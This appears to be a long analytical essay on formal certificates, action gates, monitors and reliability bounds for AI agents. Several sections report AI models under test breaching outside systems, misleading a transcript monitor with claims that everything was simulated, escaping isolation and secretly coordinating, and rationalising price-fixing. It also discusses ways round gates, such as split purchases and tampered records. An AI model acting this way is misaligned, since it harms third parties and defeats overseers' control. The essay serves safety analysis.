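On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the proof was an archive of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, and was not included in the four-page note that announced it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking.

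The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody could have read the 17 million lines in that time. Dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof, and several independently written checkers had accepted it, one in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out hidden assumptions.

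Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks and began a human-readable account with the help of three AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI had found the proof. That would be a problem if the result depended on trusting Claude, but other people could run the same checks themselves.

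Two things still need trust: the checker and the statement being proved.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export so that malicious code in the archive could not interfere.

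The other risk is a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, many of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he counts about 38 papers out of 290 whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

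The Riemann proof avoided this problem because its statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement long before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the statement. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's archive proved exactly that statement.

### Certificates for driving

A car has no such agreed theorem to prove, and its certificate has to include facts about the road. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, use readings from LiDAR, the laser distance sensor. Each reading is physical evidence that the straight line from the sensor to the point of reflection is clear. The car's main controller selects readings to show that the lane ahead is empty, and the monitor checks three things:

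- No selected point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach the edges of a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

For example, if the gaps are at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, any obstacle both wider and taller than that must be beyond the stopping distance, because otherwise it would have interrupted the pattern.

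Driving in snow shows why this is easier than having the monitor interpret the sensor data. Snowflakes reflect the laser, so a simple monitor that brakes for a few close reflections will stop for snow, while one that requires many may miss a motorcycle. With certificates, the controller filters out the snow, and the monitor doesn't rely on the filter being correct. If the controller wrongly removes the points on a real obstacle, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti, and blocked it when the researchers made the controller filter out the cables.

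The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that prepare the certificate. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries. Without them, those functions take 98 lines. The monitor was short enough for Jackson and colleagues to prove correct by hand, although the version they proved differed slightly from the one on the car.

The guarantee doesn't cover obstacles thinner than the permitted gaps, and it assumes that the rectangle covers the lane. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The sensors, brakes and low-level controls all remain in the trusted base. If a bug stops the controller from producing a certificate, the monitor will intervene even on an empty road, which can itself be dangerous.

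### Who supplies the facts

The controller in this design chooses the readings but cannot invent them, because the sensor signs each one. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tests what happens without such protection. A language model proposed designs in five fields, including drone rotors and drug formulations, and ordinary code checked them against the equations of physics.

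One request gave two stars with masses of 36 and 29 suns and asked the model to verify that their chirp mass, a quantity that astronomers use to describe merging pairs, was 50. The formula is

$M_c = \dfrac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1 + m_2)^{1/5}}$

which gives 28.1, so the system should have refused. But the checker let the model submit the masses along with the answer. A model could therefore replace them with, say, two stars of 57.4 suns each, whose chirp mass really is 50, and receive a certificate for a system nobody had asked about. On three such requests, repeated five times each, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials.

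Vyas and Stoev then changed the interface. The checker took the fixed masses from the request and calculated the chirp mass itself, so the model could supply neither. They compared the two designs under four conditions:

| Condition | False certificates, model supplies the values | False certificates, checker derives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astronomy, more random sampling | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
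| Astronomy, deliberate fault in the checking software | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

On their own, 80 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 4 percent. The design is stronger evidence, because a model cannot forge a value it has no way to write. The trials mainly test whether the software implements that design correctly. The software must also read the right masses from the request, or it will certify the wrong system even if the model makes no mistake.

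The same applies to the payment assistant's invoices. The gate has to take the amounts from the company's records, because the assistant can report amounts that add up to any payment.

### A record of permission

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses Necula's phrase for something quite different. Its certificate is a record that combines a description of the action, receipts from the software that ran it, any human approvals, and fingerprints that reveal later changes. An auditor can use it to find out who authorised the action and whether the approval could have stopped it. For some systems, the evidence arrives only after the action.

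Such a record is useful, especially when a company has to explain a mistake, but it does not prove that the action was safe. For example, a manager's signed approval of a 900-euro payment is evidence that the manager agreed, but for evidence that the company owes the money, the gate could check a list of invoices. Protecting records and judging actions were also separate functions in Wang's own test, where removing the component that protects the records made them unstable but changed none of the decisions to allow, review or block an action. Outsiders cannot check the reported perfect accuracy because Wang, who works for the company whose software the test used, withheld the test cases.

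### Proving a plan before it runs

A checker can sometimes prove that an agent's plan breaks no rules. CaMeL, which fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text, writes it as a short program in a restricted language. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates that program into a finite set of states and labels each tool call with the sources of its arguments. A program called a model checker then searches every path through those states for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The plan is simple enough for the checker to find a proof, so the agent doesn't have to write one.

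A plan might read a chat channel, extract Bob's e-mail address from the messages and send him a note. The address comes from untrusted text, so the plan breaks a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any tool runs.

Since the checker has the whole plan, it can also handle rules that a gate cannot enforce precisely, because the gate judges irreversible actions one at a time. One such rule is that every security incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated. The payment assistant's confirmation rule has the same form, and a checker could reject any plan with a path where no confirmation step follows a payment. It could not show that the bank will respond, because CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box, so its proofs cover the order of the calls but not their results.

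Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies this way. The others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it. On 97 ordinary tasks, CaMeLoT rejected seven plans that CaMeL allowed and that did what the user wanted, partly because CaMeLoT treats every uncertain source as untrusted. It also passed nine plans that CaMeL later blocked, so the run-time gate is still necessary.

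An optional stage uses a language model to turn the user's request into additional rules, so that the checker can reject a safe plan that doesn't do what the user asked. The model identified the required actions acceptably on 88 of the 97 tasks. On the other nine, a proof could be valid but for the wrong task, just as Lean code can prove the wrong theorem.

### Checking a certificate as the machine moves

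Some certificates cover a controller's behaviour in every state instead of a single action. One example is a control barrier function, which measures a machine's remaining safety margin. Engineers sometimes train a neural network to act as this function, but they must then verify the network over all the states the machine could be in, which becomes slow as the network grows. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports that, for a simulated satellite approach, a conventional verifier needed about four minutes for a network with four layers of eight neurons and had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16.

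Henzinger and colleagues check only the part of the certificate that the satellite may need soon. At each step, their monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time. If any of those states is unsafe, the monitor verifies the nearby part of the certificate's boundary, and it triggers a fail-safe if the certificate is wrong there. The monitor needs the equations of motion and the limits on thrust, but no access to the controller. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds.

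For one faulty network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead gives the fail-safe more time, but some of those warnings may concern states the satellite would never have reached. If the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region, even a correct warning may come too late.

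### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If $W(a)$ is the set of outcomes that the world model allows after action $a$, and $S$ now stands for the acceptable outcomes, the verifier has to show that

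$W(a) \subseteq S$

The proposal also allows weaker results, such as a bound on the probability of harm.

One objection is that the real outcome may not be in $W(a)$. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world, and that in fields such as biology nobody has complete enough rules or precise enough measurements for a proof to guarantee what will physically happen. Vyas and Stoev give a small example. Their software can certify that, according to a standard theory, a drug formulation will not clump, but the formulation may still fail in a laboratory where forces outside that theory matter.

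Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but argue that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can include uncertainty, so that $W(a)$ covers a wide range of outcomes, and people can inspect and challenge its assumptions because they are written down. *Planning to Stop* (2026), which certifies stopping manoeuvres for robots, lists its assumptions in this way. Its proofs apply to a real robot only if the calculated bounds are valid, the robot keeps making progress, and its controller does what the certificate assumes.

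The reply is convincing where engineers can widen the model and still prove something useful. The braking car described earlier needed 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, or 77 on a wet road. A proof that assumes only wet-road braking covers both cases but requires a longer gap. Covering ice, where the car might manage only 1 m/s², would require 210 metres. No proof can settle whether the model should include ice, so someone has to decide. No comparable equations describe how an e-mail affects the person who reads it, so a proof about that effect would depend almost entirely on how good somebody's guesses were.

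## Can a gate be trusted without any claim about the model?

The formulas for gates, backup plans and certificates do not include the model, but they hold only under certain conditions, some of which depend on the model.

### The argument

The case for trusting a gate without examining the model has five premises:

1. Every effect that matters passes through the gate.
2. The model cannot alter the gate or the information that the gate reads.
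3. The policy rules out the harm that people want to prevent.
4. The gate's picture of the world is accurate.
5. Blocking an action, or handing over to a recovery function, is itself safe.

If the gate also carries out its checks correctly, the executed actions obey the policy whatever the model proposes. For payments and e-mails, this conclusion depends only on the premises about coverage, tampering and accuracy. Safety also requires the premises about the policy and about blocking, because the policy may permit the harm, and blocking an action can itself cause harm.

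*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states a version of this argument as a theorem. In the paper's design, the model can request only actions from a finite list, and an ordinary program with no language model in it allows or denies each request. If that program is deterministic, correct and checks every request, no model output can make a denied action happen. The theorem follows almost immediately from these conditions, so the main difficulty is showing that a real system meets them.

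Wu and colleagues say their single-use execution grants don't establish that the recorded request matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, that no other path reaches the payment service, or that the outcome is correct. Whoever deploys the system has to support each of these claims separately.

### Effects that bypass the gate

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. Each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the model's task was to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

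The gate in this case was the isolation of the test environment, which should have blocked every outside connection. The assumption that every effect passes through the gate was false because a connection to the internet was open, and the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to use it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection until a later review. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal it.

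The July account described three of the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised that view in September, after finding that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it did so in only about 5 percent of reruns from that point.

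Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." These statements are compatible because the harm required both the open connection and the models' conduct.

Isolation is not always an option. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access, so a gate there would have to allow acceptable connections and block unacceptable ones.

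A model can also lead a person to take an action that never passes through the gate. Suppose the payment assistant advises its user to move their savings into a fraudulent fund, and the user makes the transfer in their own banking app. The gate cannot block the transfer because it never receives it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) builds this limit into a formal account of when a system may rely on a message. A safeguard can suppress events that the system controls, but not the steps that users take.

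A developer could treat each piece of advice as an action and check it before the user reads it. This blocks harmful advice only as well as a judge can recognise it. For a system that only gives advice, such as a medical chatbot, advice is the only thing to gate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw a system's boundary too narrowly, and that they may underestimate how deeply AI's command of language ties it to the people around it.

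### Information that the model can influence

Suppose a gate lets an assistant pay only suppliers on an approved list, and also lets it correct errors in the supplier records. If the gate reads the list from those records, the assistant can add an attacker to the list and then pay the attacker, because both actions are permitted. The gate therefore has to read from records that the assistant cannot change through any of its tools.

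A judge is harder to protect, because some of what it reads comes from the model. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about 50 percent when it didn't. In that reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. A judge inside a gate, which reviews actions before they run, could be misled in the same way.

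Removing the reasoning is not always better. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm in its reasoning.

Even when nobody tampers with the gate's information, it may be incomplete. Write $W$ for the set of situations that could be real and $o(w)$ for what the gate observes in situation $w$. Alglave and Cousot show that a sound gate in situation $w$ can allow action $a$ only if

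$\forall w' \in W:\ o(w') = o(w)\ \Rightarrow\ a\ \text{is acceptable in}\ w'$

or in words: only if the action is acceptable in every situation that looks the same to the gate. Take an invoice with a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. If the gate reads only the invoice, the two situations look identical, so it has to block both. If it can also look up a number that the supplier confirmed by phone, it can block only the fraud.

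Someone has to supply the set $W$, and the proof doesn't cover any situation they leave out. The people who ran Anthropic's tests, for example, did not account for an open internet connection. The set also has to include situations that the model can bring about, such as by talking a colleague into confirming the fraudster's number. How many of these there are depends on what the model can do, so the argument already relies on a claim about the model.

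### Harm that the policy permits

Koch notes that an agent can look harmless at each step and still produce an unacceptable result. In his example, a purchasing agent needs human approval for orders above 5,000 euros, but it could buy equipment worth 12,000 euros without approval by placing three orders of 4,000.

A better rule would add up the orders to each supplier over a month. But the agent could still split the purchase between three suppliers, or three agents could each place one order. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore argue that a policy should depend on which agent is acting, everything it has done so far, the action it proposes and the current state of the organisation. Their policies return a probability that the action would break a rule.

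This covers all three versions of the split purchase if somebody writes rules for them. Tracking more history doesn't help with a pattern nobody has thought of. The probabilities also need a source, and Kaptein and colleagues list calibrating them as an open problem.

The policy may also permit an action that the model takes for a bad reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Setting a price of 10 euros is an ordinary business decision but usually illegal if competitors have agreed on it, and a gate that checks only the price cannot distinguish the two cases.

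Someone who favours gates can answer that the harm comes from the agreement, so the policy should cover messages to competitors, and that if two actions have exactly the same effects, the model's reasons make no difference to anyone affected. This second point is right for a single action, but the reasons are also evidence about what the model will do in cases the policy doesn't cover. If only the gate stops a model from fixing prices, the model may fix them through the first channel the gate misses.

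A gate can be given some information about what led to an action. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that current permission checks don't distinguish a user's command from a command inside a document the agent is reading. Tracking where each instruction came from, as CaMeL does, can make this distinction, but it doesn't reveal a motive that arose inside the model.

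### When blocking does harm

Ray's enforcement theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect of its own, which leaves out delays, repeated attempts and any change in what the model proposes next.

Suppose an assistant is moving its user to a cheaper insurer. It cancels the old insurance, which the gate's policy allows, and then tries to buy the new insurance, which costs more than the assistant's spending limit. The gate blocks the purchase, leaving the user uninsured even though every executed action obeyed the policy. A rule that the assistant may cancel only after the new insurance has started would prevent this, and a gate could enforce it exactly. But someone has to foresee the problem, as they would for every task in which stopping halfway is worse than not starting.

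Anthropic applied the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode to the records of three incidents. The classifier would have denied 66 percent of the actions by Mythos 5, 55 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and only 7 percent of those by an internal research model, whose activity looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. A gate's effect also depends on how the model reacts to a block. In a limited number of reruns that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

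Repeated attempts don't change the outcome under an exact rule, but a judge may eventually let one through. So whether a judge's block ends the danger depends partly on whether the model stops trying.

### Containment assumes a limit on capability

The gating claim covers every possible sequence of proposals, so it is true only if no sequence can exploit a flaw in the gate or in the software underneath it. Someone may be able to prove this for a small checker, but rarely for a whole test environment, with its operating system, network and shared services. Testers of such an environment instead try to break out and report that they failed.

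As Anderson warned, that leaves the question open. To conclude that the environment will hold, they must also claim that the model won't find anything in $B$ either. If their reason is that the model isn't skilled enough, the safety argument depends on an upper limit on its capability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment meant to isolate its models, but the isolation still depended on nobody finding the flaws that testing had missed. In July 2026, agents under test used such flaws to escape and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Some of these agents, which were supposed to work separately, had also found a way to exchange messages through a shared service.

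The number of attempts matters as much as skill. Suppose one run in 100,000 finds a way out. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs. With that many independent runs, the chance that at least one gets out is

$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{141{,}006} \approx 0.76$

or about 76 percent. If agents can pass on what they find, one success may be enough for all of them.

The argument depends more on this limit when the model can send the gate a wider range of inputs. An ACAS Xu network chooses one of five advisories, and engineers can check what the surrounding software does with each. A payment request with an amount and a recipient is almost as simple, and a developer can prove that the program reading such requests handles all of them correctly, however clever the sender is. An agent that can write and run any program has far more ways to find a flaw.

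Bhattarai and Vu's finite list of actions keeps the set of possible requests small. They answer the objection that such a list is too restrictive by saying developers can add any legitimate action except unlimited, free-form execution. That exception matters for coding agents and models in security tests, which need to run programs of their own. Their environments therefore depend much more on assumptions about what the model can do than a payment gate does.

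### Usefulness assumes competence

A gate can be sound and transparent even if the agent gets nothing done. Someone who deploys an agent expects it to complete its tasks, which requires the model to propose actions that are permitted and useful.

Bhattarai and Vu illustrate how quickly small errors compound. If each agent in a chain is right 94.3 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a chain of $n$ agents is right with probability $0.943^n$, which is about 56 percent for ten agents. They use this to argue for conservative policies, since learned behaviour is unreliable. But a conservative policy turns many of the errors into blocked actions, which leaves the work undone.

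When an assistant fails to complete a task, such as booking a restaurant, the result may be only an inconvenience. But failing to reorder a patient's medicine may harm the patient. Safety then depends partly on the assistant's competence, which a gate cannot supply.

The model's competence also affects whether people keep the gate in place. Koch warns that staff will bypass controls that make a system unusable. If a model keeps proposing forbidden actions, its users may widen its permissions or give it another route to the tools. Every proof about the gate would still be valid, but the gate would no longer control all of the model's effects.

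### Are these claims easier to support than correctness?

Defenders of gates can accept all this and reply that a gate requires much less than a correct model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that guards allow strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI.

The reply is convincing for competence. If the gate reliably prevents the harmful actions and the remaining failures do little harm, a model that completes 95 percent of tasks may be good enough. Evaluators can check that completion rate with a few hundred representative trials, without having to establish a failure rate of one in a million.

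The claim that a model cannot escape is also weaker than the claim that it is correct, since a model can be wrong about nearly everything and still be unable to escape. But inability to escape is hard to establish for a capable model. A failed escape attempt is good evidence only if the model tried as hard, and as often, as it would in use. Each stronger model also requires new evidence, and as models become more competent, usefulness becomes easier to show but containment becomes harder.

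If developers can no longer show that a model is unable to break out, they can try to show that it won't attempt to. That is a claim about the model's behaviour, and the current evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated. Even so, the newer models' rates are far too high to support the claim that a model won't try to break out.

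### Assurance at the boundary or in the model

Bhattarai and Vu's best argument for putting assurance at the action boundary would apply even to a perfectly aligned model. If the user's request and an attacker's document reach the model as one stream of text, it can't reliably tell who wrote what. Their theorem that attackers can always fool a system which separates instructions from data by content alone is too strong as written, since a model that ignored every instruction could never be fooled. But a useful model has to accept some instructions, and if it recognises them only by how they look, an attacker can imitate them. Better training can make such attacks rarer, but a gate can make a forbidden payment impossible even if the model is fooled.

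They claim only that boundaries prevent actions the policy forbids. They call boundaries "one essential layer, not a complete solution", and look to alignment research to address harms from permitted actions.

People who also want evidence about the model can point to cases where a premise fails without warning. If a connection is left open by mistake, the model's conduct largely determines how much damage follows. OpenAI responded to its own incident by strengthening isolation, and in August 2026 it was also holding back its largest planned training run of that kind while it gathered more evidence of alignment. But evidence about models has failed too. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this serious, partly because the company had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

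The people who put assurance at the boundary are right about narrow rules such as the daily spending cap. If the assistant can send only well-formed requests and has no other route to the money, the cap holds without any claim about the model. But nobody has shown that those two conditions hold against everything an agent might try when it can run its own programs for 30 hours on a network full of unverified software. The safety argument for such an agent must therefore include a claim about what the model can do or will try to do.

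## How do evidence about the gate and evidence about the model combine?

When a safety argument relies on both a gate and a model, their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. If each fails on one occasion in 1,000, independence would mean that both fail together once in a million. Two fallible components usually don't fail independently, because the occasions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

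### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose that 1 percent of occasions are hard. Each component fails on 10 percent of the hard occasions and never on the easy ones, so each has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which hard occasions each one gets wrong, both fail on 1 percent of them, or one occasion in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the figure from multiplication. In general, the probability that both fail is

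$p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the overall failure rates and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the chances of failure on a particular occasion. The covariance is positive when both chances tend to be high on the same occasions.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without communicating. Most of the programs failed at least sometimes, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second program can still help a lot, but nobody can calculate how much from the two failure rates alone.

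### The backup at Sizewell B

Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor in an emergency. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

According to Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, the primary and secondary systems together had to fail on no more than one in 10 million demands (occasions that require a shutdown). Assessors accepted failure rates of one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to exactly the required rate. They knew that the systems might not fail independently, but they thought the secondary system's figure was pessimistic enough to make up for this. Littlewood objected that this argument works only if someone knows how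 strong the dependence is.

He proposed that assessors instead estimate the probability that the secondary system had any design faults, because it was simple enough that it might have none.

### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea into a proof. They call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates, so a gate with a harmless bug in its log could still be perfect. They avoid the word "correct" because it means that a component meets its written requirements, which may be wrong. A gate that flawlessly enforces the wrong policy would not be perfect. The definition leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately.

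For an agent, a demand is any occasion on which it could cause the harm in question, such as a payment. The model fails if it proposes a harmful action. Let $p_A$ be the probability of this on a random demand, and let $p_B$ now be the probability that the gate is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. If the gate is perfect, the system doesn't fail, whatever the model proposes.
2. If the gate is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it lets through every harmful action the model proposes.
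3. The system can therefore fail only if the model fails on this demand and the gate is imperfect. These two events are independent, so

$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$

The third step works because imperfection doesn't vary between demands. Whether the gate has a critical fault was settled before the demand arrived. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*. In the first urn, each ball is a possible demand, and it is black if the first component fails on that demand. In the second, each ball is a program that the development process could have produced for the second component, and it is black if the program is faulty. If you know the proportion of black balls in each urn, drawing a black ball from one tells you nothing about the next draw from the other.

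In practice, nobody knows the proportions. If the model fails during testing, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so doubt the gate too. Suppose they think the developers are equally likely to have done good work, with $p_A$ = 0.001 and $p_B$ = 0.0001, or poor work, with $p_A$ = 0.019 and $p_B$ = 0.0019. The averages are 0.01 and 0.001, which multiply to 0.00001. But the average of the two products is 0.000018, nearly twice as large. The independence in the proof still holds, because it applies once the two numbers are known.

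Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability $C$ that some shared fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both components. The bound becomes

$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates if there is no such fault. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for $C$. With $P_A$ = 0.001 and $P_B$ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, and half of it comes from $C$. With that value of $C$, no amount of evidence about the two systems at Sizewell B could have supported the required one in 10 million.

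They also describe a method from Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that avoids estimating $C$: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90 percent confident of the same for $p_B$, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million. That leaves up to 15 percent doubt, however small the claimed failure rate is.

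### What each kind of evidence buys

If a model fails on 1 percent of demands and a gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per demand. With no claim about the model, its failure probability $p_A$ has to be set to 1, and the bound is 0.001. Evidence about the model lowers the bound on a single demand by a factor of 100.

Most of that advantage disappears over many demands. The system can fail at some point during $N$ independent demands only if the gate is imperfect and the model fails at least once, so the probability of any failure is at most

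$p_B \times \left(1 - (1-p_A)^N\right)$

With $p_B$ = 0.001, the limits per million systems are:

| Demands | $p_A$ = 0.0001 | $p_A$ = 0.01 | No claim about the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 634 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After 1,000 demands, the model's 1 percent failure rate barely lowers the limit, because a model that fails this often will almost certainly have tested any fault in the gate by then. But the limit never rises above $p_B$. As Zhao and colleagues note, a component's chance of never failing, over any length of time, is at least the probability that it is perfect.

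If a single failure would be a catastrophe and the agent acts often, improving the gate therefore reduces risk most. Halving $p_B$ halves every number in the table. Making the model 100 times more reliable does not change the result after 100,000 demands, and showing that its failure rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure by the $3/n$ rule. This supports the argument in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) that assurance should concentrate on the safe use of AI instead of on "safe AI".

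Evidence about the model matters more when harm accumulates. If the gate is imperfect and nobody repairs it, 100,000 demands could produce about 1,000 harmful payments with the less reliable model and about 10 with the better one. With the better model, the first harmful payment would also come after about 10,000 demands on average instead of 100, which would give people more time to find the fault.

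The limit also applies to only one version of the gate. If developers release ten versions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that at least one is imperfect may be as high as 1 percent.

### Wrong policies and shared sensors

The bound does not account for a policy that permits the harm. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the policy does, that doubt belongs in $C$ and raises the bound from 0.00001 to about 0.01. The new bound is very pessimistic, because it assumes that a system with a bad policy fails on every demand, but it shows that a proof of the gate's code gives little assurance if the policy is doubtful.

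An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows how one mistake can make both a system and its monitor fail. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two computers that could control the fuel pumps, the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby blame a flawed idea of what counted as a healthy computer, which affected both the fuel control and the warning.

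They recommend deriving a monitor's rules from the safety argument for the whole system, because mistakes are often in the requirements of individual components. A rule about how fuel is distributed between the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier. For a payment agent, this means deriving the policy from the losses people want to prevent, independently of the agent's instructions.

A gate's coverage also matters. In 1989, a minister told the British Parliament that Sizewell B's primary system was designed to protect against all faults, and its secondary system only against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system did not cover the rarest faults, so the bound could not apply to them.

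Shared information causes a similar problem. For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of dangerous failures by

$M + F_A \times P_B$

where $F_A$ is the main system's own failure rate and $M$ is the rate of failures from anything it shares with the monitor. Suppose a car's driving model fails once in 100 hours, its monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, and both use a camera that misleads them once in 10,000 hours. The bound is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 per hour. Even a perfect monitor would leave 0.0001, so the better investment is a separate sensor.

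### When the gate is a learned judge

A learned judge's developers usually know that it misses some violations, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound reduces to $p_A$. The judge can still prevent a great deal of harm, but calculating how much requires measuring how often it and the model fail together.

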